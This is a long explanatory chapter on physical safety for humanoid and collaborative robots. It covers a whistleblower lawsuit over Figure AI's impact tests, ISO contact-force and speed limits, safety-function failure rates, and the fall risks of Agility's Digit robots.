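While Figure 02 was loading parts at Spartanburg, Figure AI's head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, was measuring how badly the same model could hurt someone. The company dismissed Gruendel, a robot safety engineer who previously worked at Amazon, in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He says the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. None of the incidents reported from his complaint took place at BMW.

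The complaint's main claim about severity comes from impact tests in July 2025. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. Limits on contact force for collaborative arms draw on such thresholds. By his calculation, the robot's blow had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says he warned Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and got no answer.

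He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it. The punch left a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. If the account is accurate, the failure was dangerous, because only luck protected the employee.

Gruendel alleges that he told the chief engineer to act immediately to keep staff away from the robots. He pressed for an emergency stop button, and says the company cooperated at first but then largely dropped the work. He also alleges that it removed another safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

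The complaint contains less information about how often such malfunctions occurred, which a lack of records would explain. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risk. He came to believe that near misses were happening and that nobody was recording them. Without such records, a company can't estimate its rate of dangerous failures, even if it carefully counts misplaced parts.

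A Figure AI spokesperson said that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that the company gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He also says that he received a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact tests, with a note praising his work. He alleges that, in the month it closed a funding round valuing it at $39 billion, the company "gutted" a safety plan it had shown to investors. He wants damages and a jury trial.

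No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported in the year since. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock from December 2026, still covers the lawsuit. The court has to decide why Figure AI dismissed Gruendel, and it could find for either side without establishing how hard the robot hits. Both parties have money at stake, and news reports have not included the test data or the method behind the skull calculation. The claim is plausible on its face, since a machine that swings sheet metal into place in 2 seconds needs fast, strong arms. Figure AI could answer it most simply by publishing its own measurements of force and speed.

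### What throughput leaves out

Gruendel's force measurements could be right even if Figure 02 also met every target at BMW, because accuracy describes where the parts ended up, not what happens if an arm hits someone's head. Like robot A, Figure 02 could succeed at nearly every task and still be unfit to work beside people.

At exactly 99% accuracy, the 30,000 loads at Spartanburg would have included 300 failures. All 300 could have been parts placed a few millimetres out of position, or three of them could have been panels dropped or swung into a walkway. The accuracy would be the same in both cases, and so would the number of interventions if the robot recovered by itself. Telling the two cases apart would require a log of what the robot did in each failure and whether a person was within reach. The log would also need to include dangerous movements during successful loads, because an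 arm that sweeps through a walkway and then places its part correctly counts as a success. Even a complete log of 1,250 hours would provide little evidence about a failure that happens once in several years.

Google's tests are slightly more relevant. According to Le Fil Robotique, the model completed 43% more tasks near people when it could reason about its surroundings while working. But this figure measures completed tasks, not how often the robot touched anyone or how hard.

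Counting interventions can work against safety. Figure AI counts the times a person must pause or reset the robot and aims for zero. Stopping the robot because it is moving strangely near a colleague adds to that count, just as resetting it after a jam does. If managers push staff to lower the number, some will hesitate to stop the robot. A factory can avoid this by recording precautionary stops separately and setting no target for them.

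## Collaborative arms: limits on force and on the failure of safety functions

Neither BMW nor Figure AI has published how hard Figure's humanoids can hit a person. For ordinary robot arms, numerical limits on contact have existed since 2016, and companies use them to run arms within touching distance of people. A task in which a person and a robot share a space and may touch is called a collaborative application. One set of limits caps how hard the arm may press or strike a person, which keeps the severity of contact low. Another caps how often the safety functions that enforce those limits may fail. Neither set depends on how often the robot succeeds at its task.

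ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually known as ISO/TS 15066, points out that keeping people away from a moving robot prevents companies from automating many jobs that need occasional human help. It describes four ways to share a space. The robot can stop when a person enters, a person can guide the arm by hand, or the robot can slow and stop as someone approaches. In the fourth, power and force limiting, the robot keeps working and may touch the person, but only gently.

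### Limits for each part of the body

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists the limits that ISO adopted. They cover 29 points on the body, grouped into 12 regions. Each region has a limit on force, and each point has a limit on pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. An application must meet both limits.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Force when struck and free to move | Pressure when clamped |
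|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit for a blow is twice the limit for clamping because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, and because a body part that can move away escapes some of the force. A hand caught between the gripper and a table cannot move away, and the arm may keep pressing. The doubled limit does not apply to the head and face.

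The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which 100 people reported when pressure began to hurt. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the people tested began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. DGUV later acknowledged that nobody had verified the existing limits in experiments on people.

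Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, set out to replace them. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body, without injuring anyone. For clamping, a hand-cranked device pushed a small block into the skin at one millimetre per second until the person felt slight pain and pressed a switch that made the block spring back. For blows, a pendulum struck the same place repeatedly, usually 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the person said "stop". The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles.

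With a blunt, padded surface, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in clamping. That is close to ISO's factor of two, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body part, so the standard factor is too high for some parts. The doctors involved allowed no tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control essential functions.

Behrens and colleagues also question whether pain is the right limit. They expect pain-based limits to make robots slow, and early findings suggest that bruising starts at about three times the force that pain does. A limit based on bruising would let robots work much faster, but it would also let them hurt people routinely without bruising them. Workers who expect to be hurt may reasonably refuse to stand next to such a robot.

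### From a force limit to a speed limit

An arm has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone to keep the force of the collision within the limit. Many arms sense a collision from a change in motor current and then stop or back away, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that this happens too late to reduce the first spike of force much.

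Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from a simple model. The robot is a moving mass, m_R, the body part is a mass at rest, m_H, and the tissue between them is a spring with stiffness k. The spring is most compressed, and the force highest, at the instant when both masses move at the same speed. By then the pair has lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before contact and μ is the reduced mass:

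1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

The spring has stored that energy, which for a force F is F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F:

v = F / √(μk)

The standard calculates m_R as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of its load. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, calculate an m_R of 5.54 kg for a light arm made by Franka Emika and 10.87 kg for a larger one, the UR10e from Universal Robots, both unloaded. For a hand, the standard uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m).

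If the lighter arm strikes a free hand, the reduced mass μ is 5.54 × 0.6 / 6.14 = 0.54 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. For a strike to the chest, the reduced mass is therefore 4.87 kg and the speed limit is 0.80 m/s.

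Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the effective mass of a clamped body part, m_H, as infinite, because the part cannot recoil. The reduced mass then equals the robot's mass, and the lower limit for clamping applies.

| Contact | Light arm (5.54 kg) | Larger arm (10.87 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 1.39 m/s | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 0.22 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.80 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
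| Chest, clamped | 0.38 m/s | 0.27 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the robot pushes it away, and doubling the robot's mass makes almost no difference. If the hand is clamped, the same arm has to move about six times more slowly. The arm's safe speed therefore depends mostly on whether it can trap someone's hand against something.

The final draft of the 2025 standard also had a reduced-speed mode. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe in this mode. But 0.25 m/s exceeds the formula's limit for either arm if it clamps a hand.

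### What happens when someone measures

The model leaves out much, including the arm's posture, which changes how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. Kirschner and colleagues tested the model on four commercial arms by driving them into a fixed force-measuring device. They focused on a common case that the 2016 text defines inconsistently, in which the arm hits a trapped hand but senses the collision and backs off within half a second. This counts as clamping under one definition because the hand cannot move, but as a free impact under another because the contact is short.

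An integrator, the company that combines an arm with its tool and workpieces, could therefore justify very different speeds. Treating the contact as a free impact allowed about 1.3 m/s. Treating the hand as immovable, while keeping the 280 N limit for short contact, allowed only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. The team did not test the higher speed because it expected forces above 500 N, the most the device could take. At the lower speeds, with the contact point nearer the robot's base, the four arms produced between 289 and 427 N, all above the limit that the calculation was supposed to keep them under.

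This is why integrators measure contact instead of relying on the formula. In the procedure DGUV describes, the integrator first identifies where the arm could realistically hit or trap someone, then fixes a measuring device at each of those places. The device contains a pressure sensor and a spring as stiff as the body part, sometimes with a rubber pad that imitates soft tissue. The arm runs into it at working speed. If the force is too high, the integrator lowers the speed or the force setting. If only the pressure is too high, the tool may need rounder edges or padding.

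ISO/TS 15066 set limits but gave no specific instructions for testing them, so others wrote the methods. In the United States, the industry association RIA (2018) published a procedure covering where to secure the measuring device, how fast the arm should move and how to analyse the results. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) reports that an international project to develop a common method began in 2021.

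Under DGUV's rule, a limit on speed or force counts in the measurement only if it is a safety function. If a neural network has learned to slow the arm near people, the integrator must switch that behaviour off for the test or assume the highest speed the arm can reach.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes of measurements to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and they estimate a little over five hours for three points and two body parts. The integrator has to repeat this work whenever the cell changes. That may be acceptable for an arm that will do the same job for a year, but a general-purpose robot with a new task every morning would spend more than half of each shift on tests.

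### How rarely a safety function may fail

A speed limit doesn't protect anyone if the safety function that enforces it has stopped working. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the risk of such a failure in performance levels. To find the level a function needs, the designer judges whether the injury it should prevent would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether avoiding the injury would be possible or scarcely possible. A diagram called a risk graph gives the level for each combination of answers.

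| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Required for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | slight injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | slight injury, with both; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
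| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | serious injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | serious injury, with both |

An arm requires level d if it could break a bone at full speed and the worker beside it is there all day but can usually step back. DGUV asks for level d for the safety functions of collaborative arms, which typically monitor speed, position and force. It also asks for a structure in which a single fault cannot disable the function.

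In Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026), David Brandt, chief technology officer of the arm maker Universal Robots, applies the same questions to a walking robot that could fall on someone. He arrives at performance level c or e, depending on the surroundings.

Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of the components and the way they are connected, rather than watching an arm for a million hours to confirm its level. Suppose two separate circuits measure the arm's speed, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The controller compares them continuously and stops the arm if they disagree, so one broken circuit stops the arm before it can injure anyone. The main remaining danger is that a single cause, such as a voltage spike, disables both circuits. If 2% of failures have a shared cause, the function fails dangerously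 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is within level d.

Duplication would do little for a learned policy. Two copies of one neural network given the same image will make the same mistake, so they would share nearly all of their failures.

### A 90% policy with a level d safety function

An arm whose learned policy makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds at 90% of them would fail six times an hour. If its speed monitoring is at the weak end of level d, the monitoring would fail dangerously 0.000001 times an hour. The same machine can have both rates, even though one is six million times the other, because the first counts failed tasks and the second counts failures that would leave nothing to stop the arm from moving too fast.

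Suppose one failed attempt in 100 sends the arm towards a person faster than the limit. That happens 0.06 times an hour, or about 120 times in a working year of 2,000 hours. The speed monitoring stops the arm each time, so the person is in danger only after the monitoring has failed, which happens about once in a million hours. If nobody notices the fault, the next fast movement comes about 17 hours later on average. A person beside this arm can therefore expect to face an unprotected fast movement about once in 500 working years.

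Now suppose that better training raises the success rate to 99% and also makes dangerous movements ten times rarer. Once the monitoring fails, a dangerous movement still follows after about 170 hours, so the person's risk hardly changes, at about once in 500 years. If the company kept the better policy but replaced the monitoring with the weakest that level a allows, the risk would rise to about once in five years. The risk of this kind of injury therefore depends far more on the quality of the safety function than on that of the policy.

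A fleet of ten thousand such arms would run for a total of 20 million hours a year. At the weak end of level d, about 20 of them would still lose their speed monitoring in that time.

The argument works only if the safety function does not depend on the policy. It has to measure the arm's speed, position and force with its own circuits, and be able to stop the arm whatever the policy commands. Sharif (2026) likewise argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* that, because AI behaviour is partly random, the safety system beneath it must behave predictably even when the AI misreads the scene. Sharif has a commercial interest in this idea as a founder of the robot safety company 3Laws, but DGUV's rule on measurement also implies it.

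A policy that fails often remains a nuisance even with perfect monitoring. The 120 stops a year interrupt work, and bumps below the limits don't trigger a stop. DGUV wants designers to keep contact to a minimum, so painlessness alone would not make it acceptable for an arm to nudge the person beside it six times an hour. Stopping can also cause harm, because the brakes may trap a person's hand under the arm. DGUV requires a way for the person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

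### Injuries that a force limit does not prevent

A performance level describes how rarely a safety function fails, not whether the limit it enforces is the right one. The difference is clearest with a sharp tool. If an arm presses on the back of a hand with 140 N over one square centimetre, the pressure is below the limit for that spot. The same force through an edge of a tenth of a square centimetre produces 1,400 N/cm², about seven times the limit. To stay within the limit with that edge, the light arm in the example could move no faster than about 3 centimetres a second.

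Roberta Nelson Shea led the international group that revised the robot standards. At a safety conference in 2016, she asked whether a force-limited robot handling a knife was an acceptable collaborative application, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Under ISO/TS 15066, according to Kirschner and colleagues, sharp contact should be avoided in all cases. In practice that means a guard around the blade or a barrier around the robot.

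A light metal part fresh from an oven can burn someone at a contact force far below any limit in the table, even when every safety function on the arm works correctly.

While the arm holds a heavy workpiece, the workpiece's mass adds to the robot's. If the larger arm in the example is set to a speed that is safe for a clamped hand when the gripper is empty, picking up a 10 kg part raises the predicted force on the hand from 140 to 194 N. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration. If the arm drops the part, limits on the arm no longer control the part's motion. A 10 kg part that falls one metre lands with 98 joules of energy, whereas the limit in the model for the tissue of a hand is about half a joule. The limits don't cover feet. Force limiting would therefore not reduce the danger from the dropped load that made robot A unfit to work beside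 people.

The head is a problem because its limits are so low. The formula allows the light arm only 0.15 m/s if it could hit a face that can move away, and 0.10 m/s if the face cannot. DGUV rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx. It advises arranging the workplace so that the arm cannot reach anyone's head, usually with a safety function that restricts where the arm can go. Keeping the arm away from people's heads is practical at a fixed bench where the arm works at waist height. But DGUV tells designers to expect people to lean in to watch and to bend down for falling parts, which brings the head to the height of the arm. A robot that drops things often, as Amazon's stowing robot does, would give people more reasons to bend down.

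### The price of moving slowly

Suppose an arm travels two metres in each cycle and needs another three seconds to grip and release. Ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down, it completes about 810 cycles an hour at the speed limit for a free hand, 295 at the limit for a clamped hand, and 160 at the limit for a clamped face. These limits slow the arm in every cycle, whether or not anyone is near.

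Integrators can recover some of the loss by removing places where a hand could get trapped, by using lighter arms, or by letting the arm move fast when the area is empty and slowing it as someone approaches. Changing speed this way requires sensors that detect people, and that detection becomes a safety function too. Zanella and colleagues find that most factories don't use systems that adapt to which body part is at risk, partly because the technology is immature and partly because smaller companies prefer simple, cheap systems. These factories assume the worst case and accept the slow speed. A buyer who finds 295 cycles too few may well decide to buy a fast arm and a fence instead.

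### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its use in an application. The contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 moved into an annex of Part 2, and Zanella and colleagues note that they did not change. The force limits that DGUV describes as never verified on people therefore still apply, although when ISO first published them it expected them to evolve.

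ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than before. It divides robots into two classes with different requirements and adds a test for the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. It also covers cybersecurity, because someone could defeat a speed limit by changing it remotely. According to The Robot Report, the series now includes guidance on grippers and other tools, which used to be in a separate document.

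ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now describes only applications as collaborative, because the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the place as much as on the arm. A company can no longer call a job safe just because the arm is rounded and lightweight.

This makes sense for an arm with one job but is awkward for a general-purpose robot, whose application changes whenever it picks up something new. DGUV requires new measurements after a change of program or parts, and a learned policy has no fixed program to measure. An integrator could test the worst combination of speed, weight and shape that the robot might produce, then forbid everything beyond it. A force sensor in the wrist can enforce a weight limit and could be built as a safety function.

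Sharpness is harder, because the robot would have to recognise a knife from camera images before picking it up. If ten knives turned up in an eight-hour shift and the network recognised 99.9% of them, it would miss about one every 100 shifts. That is 0.00125 misses an hour, 1,250 times the highest rate that level d allows.

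## Agility's Digit: a walking robot that can fall on people

A collaborative arm stands on a fixed base, so its safety functions can stop it and cut the power if anything goes wrong, but cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall over.

Digit is a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins, called totes, around warehouses and factories. Its maker, Agility Robotics, spun off from Oregon State University in 2015, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit works at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours, about 50 times as many as Figure AI's robots at BMW.

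At a trade show in 2025, a Digit moved 66 totes an hour with a success rate of 98% to 100%, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). At that speed, a robot that fell once in 1,000 hours would move about 66,000 totes between falls. Any of those falls could break someone's leg, but they would lower the robot's success rate by less than 0.002 percentage points.

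### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A welding arm is safe after either, because brakes hold its joints and nothing moves until someone restarts it. The arm needs no working computer or battery to stay still, so engineers can rely on either stop even when they don't know what has failed.

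Digit is dynamically stable, which means it must keep moving or correcting itself to stay upright. Its weight sits almost a metre above two small feet. Sensors measure its lean, and motors push its feet against the ground to correct it. Without power, the motors can't correct the lean, and gravity increases it. A rigid body as tall as Digit roughly doubles its lean every quarter of a second, so one that starts at 5 degrees reaches the floor in about 1.3 seconds.

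### The energy of a fall

A fall releases energy equal to m·g·h, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. For a robot that ends up flat on the floor, h is roughly 45% of its height. The current model, Digit 4, is 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 65 kg:

65 × 9.81 × 0.79 ≈ 500 joules

A 10 kg box would have to fall about five metres to release as much energy. Digit 4 is typical in size. Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives an average height of 1.63 metres and weight of 66 kg for current humanoids. Digit 4's successor, Digit 5, is much heavier, at 129 kg, and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists its humanoid at 90 kg and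 1.9 metres.

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 at half size (invented) | 8 kg | 0.88 m | 30 J |
| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 1.63 m | 475 J |
| Digit 4 | 65 kg | 1.75 m | 500 J |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 1.90 m | 755 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 1.81 m | 1,030 J |

A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times the energy. Videos of people standing next to child-sized humanoids are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous full-size ones are.

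A bystander would absorb only part of this energy, but a small part is enough to exceed the contact limits for collaborative arms, which correspond to about 1.6 joules for a blow to the chest. If Digit 4 toppled like a rigid pole towards someone 0.9 metres away, the top of the robot would reach that person at about shoulder height and 2.7 metres per second, just under a second after the lean passed 5 degrees. By then the fall would have released about 80 joules. The speed is also more than ten times the 0.25 metres per second above which the Indian risk guide does not treat the chance of getting out of the way as reducing the risk.

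Prather and Keller warn that a robot weighing over 60 kg can also trap whatever is underneath it after it falls. If half of Digit 4's weight rested on someone's chest, the force would be about 320 newtons, more than twice the limit for clamping. For Digit 5 it would be about 630 newtons.

### Brooks's three metres

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. His former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of factory robots designed to work near people. Brooks considers a source of energy beyond the robot's gravitational potential energy, m·g·h.

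People walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Most humanoid robots are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors drive their legs hard to restore balance. If that works, the legs push against the ground and the extra energy drains away within a few hundred milliseconds. But if the feet leave the ground while the legs are still moving fast, the legs hit whatever is in the way.

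A reader asked Brooks why the robot couldn't cut its motors as soon as it detected a fall. He answered that the limbs would already be moving, "like an axe falling on you", and that the heavy body would still come down. Cutting the motors sooner would make the robot fall more often, because it would lose power during stumbles it could have recovered from.

Brooks's figure of three metres seems reasonable, although he doesn't derive it. A robot that fell rigidly would reach about 1.8 metres, and a stumbling step, an outstretched arm or a flying tote could account for the rest. The distance would be hard to keep in a warehouse, because a circle with a radius of three metres covers about 28 square metres. According to Claims Journal, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that customers can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet,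 each enclosure would cover about 19 square metres, which is less than the circle Brooks's rule requires.

His evidence is mostly physics and personal experience, including standing too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago. He gives no rate of falls or injuries, and he has a commercial interest, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots. But the physics doesn't depend on that interest, and a wheeled robot that stands upright without power can still use a category 0 stop.

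### How Digit's stops changed

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote stop button for functional safety. The button depends on someone watching the robot and reacting in time. Reacting and pressing it can easily take a second, and by then a fall is nearly over.

The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When Digit lost contact with the controller, it fell, presumably because it was set to cut the power when it lost the signal. That is sensible for a robot arm, which shouldn't keep running when it can't receive a stop command. On Digit it made a communication fault dangerous, and the safety system would have caused a fall every time the connection dropped.

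The next version carried its safety controller on board, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World reports that the controller's safety functions meet performance level d. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which Digit uses if it loses communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that in this stop the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

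A category 1 stop solves only part of the problem, because the robot's motors, battery and balance software must keep working until the robot has come to rest.

| What goes wrong | Category 0 stop | Category 1 stop |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps into Digit's path | Digit falls | Digit halts under control |
| Digit loses its connection | Digit falls | Digit halts under control |
| The balance software fails | Digit falls | Digit probably falls |
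| The battery or a leg motor fails | Digit falls | Digit probably falls |

The level d rating therefore limits only how often the safety controller fails to perform its function, not how often Digit trips, slips or breaks a knee joint. Agility decided that these measures weren't enough to protect people. Every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers, which separate it from employees when it presents "motion and stability risks". Agility's account doesn't include the number of falls. Behind a barrier, a fall mostly causes delays and repairs, so the 65,000 hours show that Digit can do useful work in a workcell but don't show that it could safely do the same work outside one.

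### What Digit 5 adds

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work without barriers. The company calls its goal cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance. In a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, explained that people and robots in cooperative work can be in the same place but don't touch the same things, whereas in collaborative work they can touch the same object at the same time. Digit 5 therefore doesn't have to meet the force limits for collaborative arms in normal use, as long as it keeps its distance.

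Wheeled warehouse robots already protect people by slowing down or stopping when anything gets too close. Wise explained that this isn't enough for Digit, because its job is to walk up to shelves and pick things up. It has to tell a person from a shelf and stay balanced while it responds.

凤凰网 describes three additions. AI algorithms and several types of sensor detect people, and the robot can steer around them, stop or squat. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. A separate safety controller responds in stages when someone enters a danger zone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

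A kneeling robot rests on its knees and feet, so it has a wider base and may not need to balance. If it doesn't, cutting the power is safe again. Kneeling also lowers its centre of mass. If that halves the height of the fall, a Digit 5 that tips over anyway releases about 515 joules, roughly as much as a standing Digit 4.

Digit has to finish kneeling before a person is close enough for it to fall on them. Suppose someone walks towards Digit at 1.6 metres per second while Digit walks towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.3 seconds to recognise the person, and the robot takes another 1.5 seconds to slow down and kneel. In that time the person covers 2.9 metres and the robot about 1.1. Because a fall can reach another 1.8 metres, Digit would have to start reacting when the person is 5.7 metres away (the individual distances are rounded), but at a blind corner it may not see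 them until they are two metres away.

Sensors outside the robot could help at corners. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with Fort Robotics, a company that makes safety controls for machines. Fort's contribution includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that extend Digit's detection beyond its own sensors. The pendant can stop a robot that walks somewhere it shouldn't, but it can't stop a fall that has already begun. As with the old external controller, a lost signal must not make the robot fall.

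### A neural network as a safety function

The collaborative arms described earlier can tolerate many mistakes by a learned policy because simple circuits independently monitor the arm's speed and force. No equally simple circuit can recognise a person. An Agility executive interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says that a robot approaching someone in an aisle must first recognise that the person is "a human, not a stone pillar". Digit 5 uses a learned model for this, so its safety function now includes a neural network.

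The model runs on Halos, a system of hardware and software from the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia says part of the chip, called the safety island, has its own power supply, clock and connections, so it can keep working if the main processor crashes. The safety island's hardware can support safety functions up to SIL 3, a grade in a related standard that covers about the same failure rates as performance level e.

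That grade covers faults in the electronics and in how engineers developed them, but not how often the network fails to detect a person. A chip with no faults can still run a network that misses a worker crouching behind a stack of totes.

If failing to detect a person counts like any other dangerous failure, the target is extremely demanding. Suppose Digit meets 20 people an hour. At the weak end of level d, it could miss only one person in a million hours, or one in 20 million encounters. A network that recognised 99.99% of people in time would miss one every 500 hours, 2,000 times too often.

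A miss injures nobody unless the robot also falls or walks into the person. Suppose each of the 20 people spends five seconds within reach of a fall, and Digit falls once in 1,000 hours. Someone is then within reach 2.8% of the time, so without any detection Digit would fall where it could hit someone about once in 36,000 hours. A fleet of 150 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have about eight such falls a year. If the network recognised 99.9% of people in time, and misses and falls were unrelated, the fleet would have one about every 120 years.

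However, failing to detect a person and falling may be related. Someone who appears suddenly from behind a rack is harder to detect and may also bump into the robot, making it fall. Poor lighting could hide both a person and the pallet that Digit trips over.

Kneeling adds a risk because the robot does it when people are near. Suppose one encounter in 20 begins at a blind corner, so that Digit kneels within reach of someone once an hour. If it fell once in every 10,000 of these kneels, it would fall near a person once in 10,000 hours, more than three times as often as with no detection. For detection to reduce falls near people, Digit would have to kneel at least 36,000 times for each fall. Agility would therefore need to show that both detection and kneeling are reliable. Kneeling would be easier to test because engineers can make a robot kneel thousands of times in a laboratory with nobody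 near it.

### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 would require

Older safety standards deal mainly with components that wear out and software that engineers wrote line by line. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation, concerns the use of AI in safety functions. Agility Robotics contributes to the specification and wants it to address two principles.

One approach is to measure the AI's safety performance. Developers would test how often the model fails, find out why, detect failures where they can, and tell users what risk remains. For Digit, this should mean reporting separate results for people who are crouching, partly hidden or badly lit, since an average over mostly easy scenes would hide failures in the dangerous ones.

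The other is to keep checking the model once it is in use. A model that performed well in tests may perform worse if the warehouse changes its lighting or uniforms. Someone has to notice this and be able to correct the model or withdraw it from service.

Nvidia has built an automatic check of this kind into a related system that monitors a site through fixed cameras. Software checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data. If it detects any of these, the system stops relying on the AI and returns to a safe operating state. In Nvidia's example, an autonomous forklift goes back to using its own safety sensors, which the system had muted while nobody was around.

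Unreliable onboard detection is harder for Digit to handle, since it may have no simpler sensor to fall back on. It could kneel until conditions improved, but if the monitor that triggered this raised frequent false alarms, Digit would be as much of a nuisance as robot B, and workers would have a reason to bypass the monitor. A monitor could also miss the most difficult case, in which the image looks ordinary but the network fails to detect the person.

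The specification isn't finished. Nvidia leads the work on it, and the companies that will use it are helping to write it. Few others know as much about these systems, but these companies also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

### What performance level a fall requires

In Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation*, the company's David Brandt answers the three questions of the risk graph to grade the function that stops a robot from falling.

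- A falling robot of more than 30 kg can injure someone. The severity may be low in a controlled workplace with protective footwear, no children and no stairs, but is otherwise high.
- Exposure is high because people work close to the robot.
- Avoidance is often impossible, for instance if the robot falls on someone from behind.

These answers give level c for the controlled workplace and level e elsewhere. Brandt's answer for the controlled workplace looks lenient, even though he has a reason to set a high bar because Universal Robots sells arms that compete with humanoids. Safety shoes protect the toes, but Digit 5 weighs four times as much as his example and would hit the head or shoulders first. With a serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding the hazard, the graph gives level e in a factory too.

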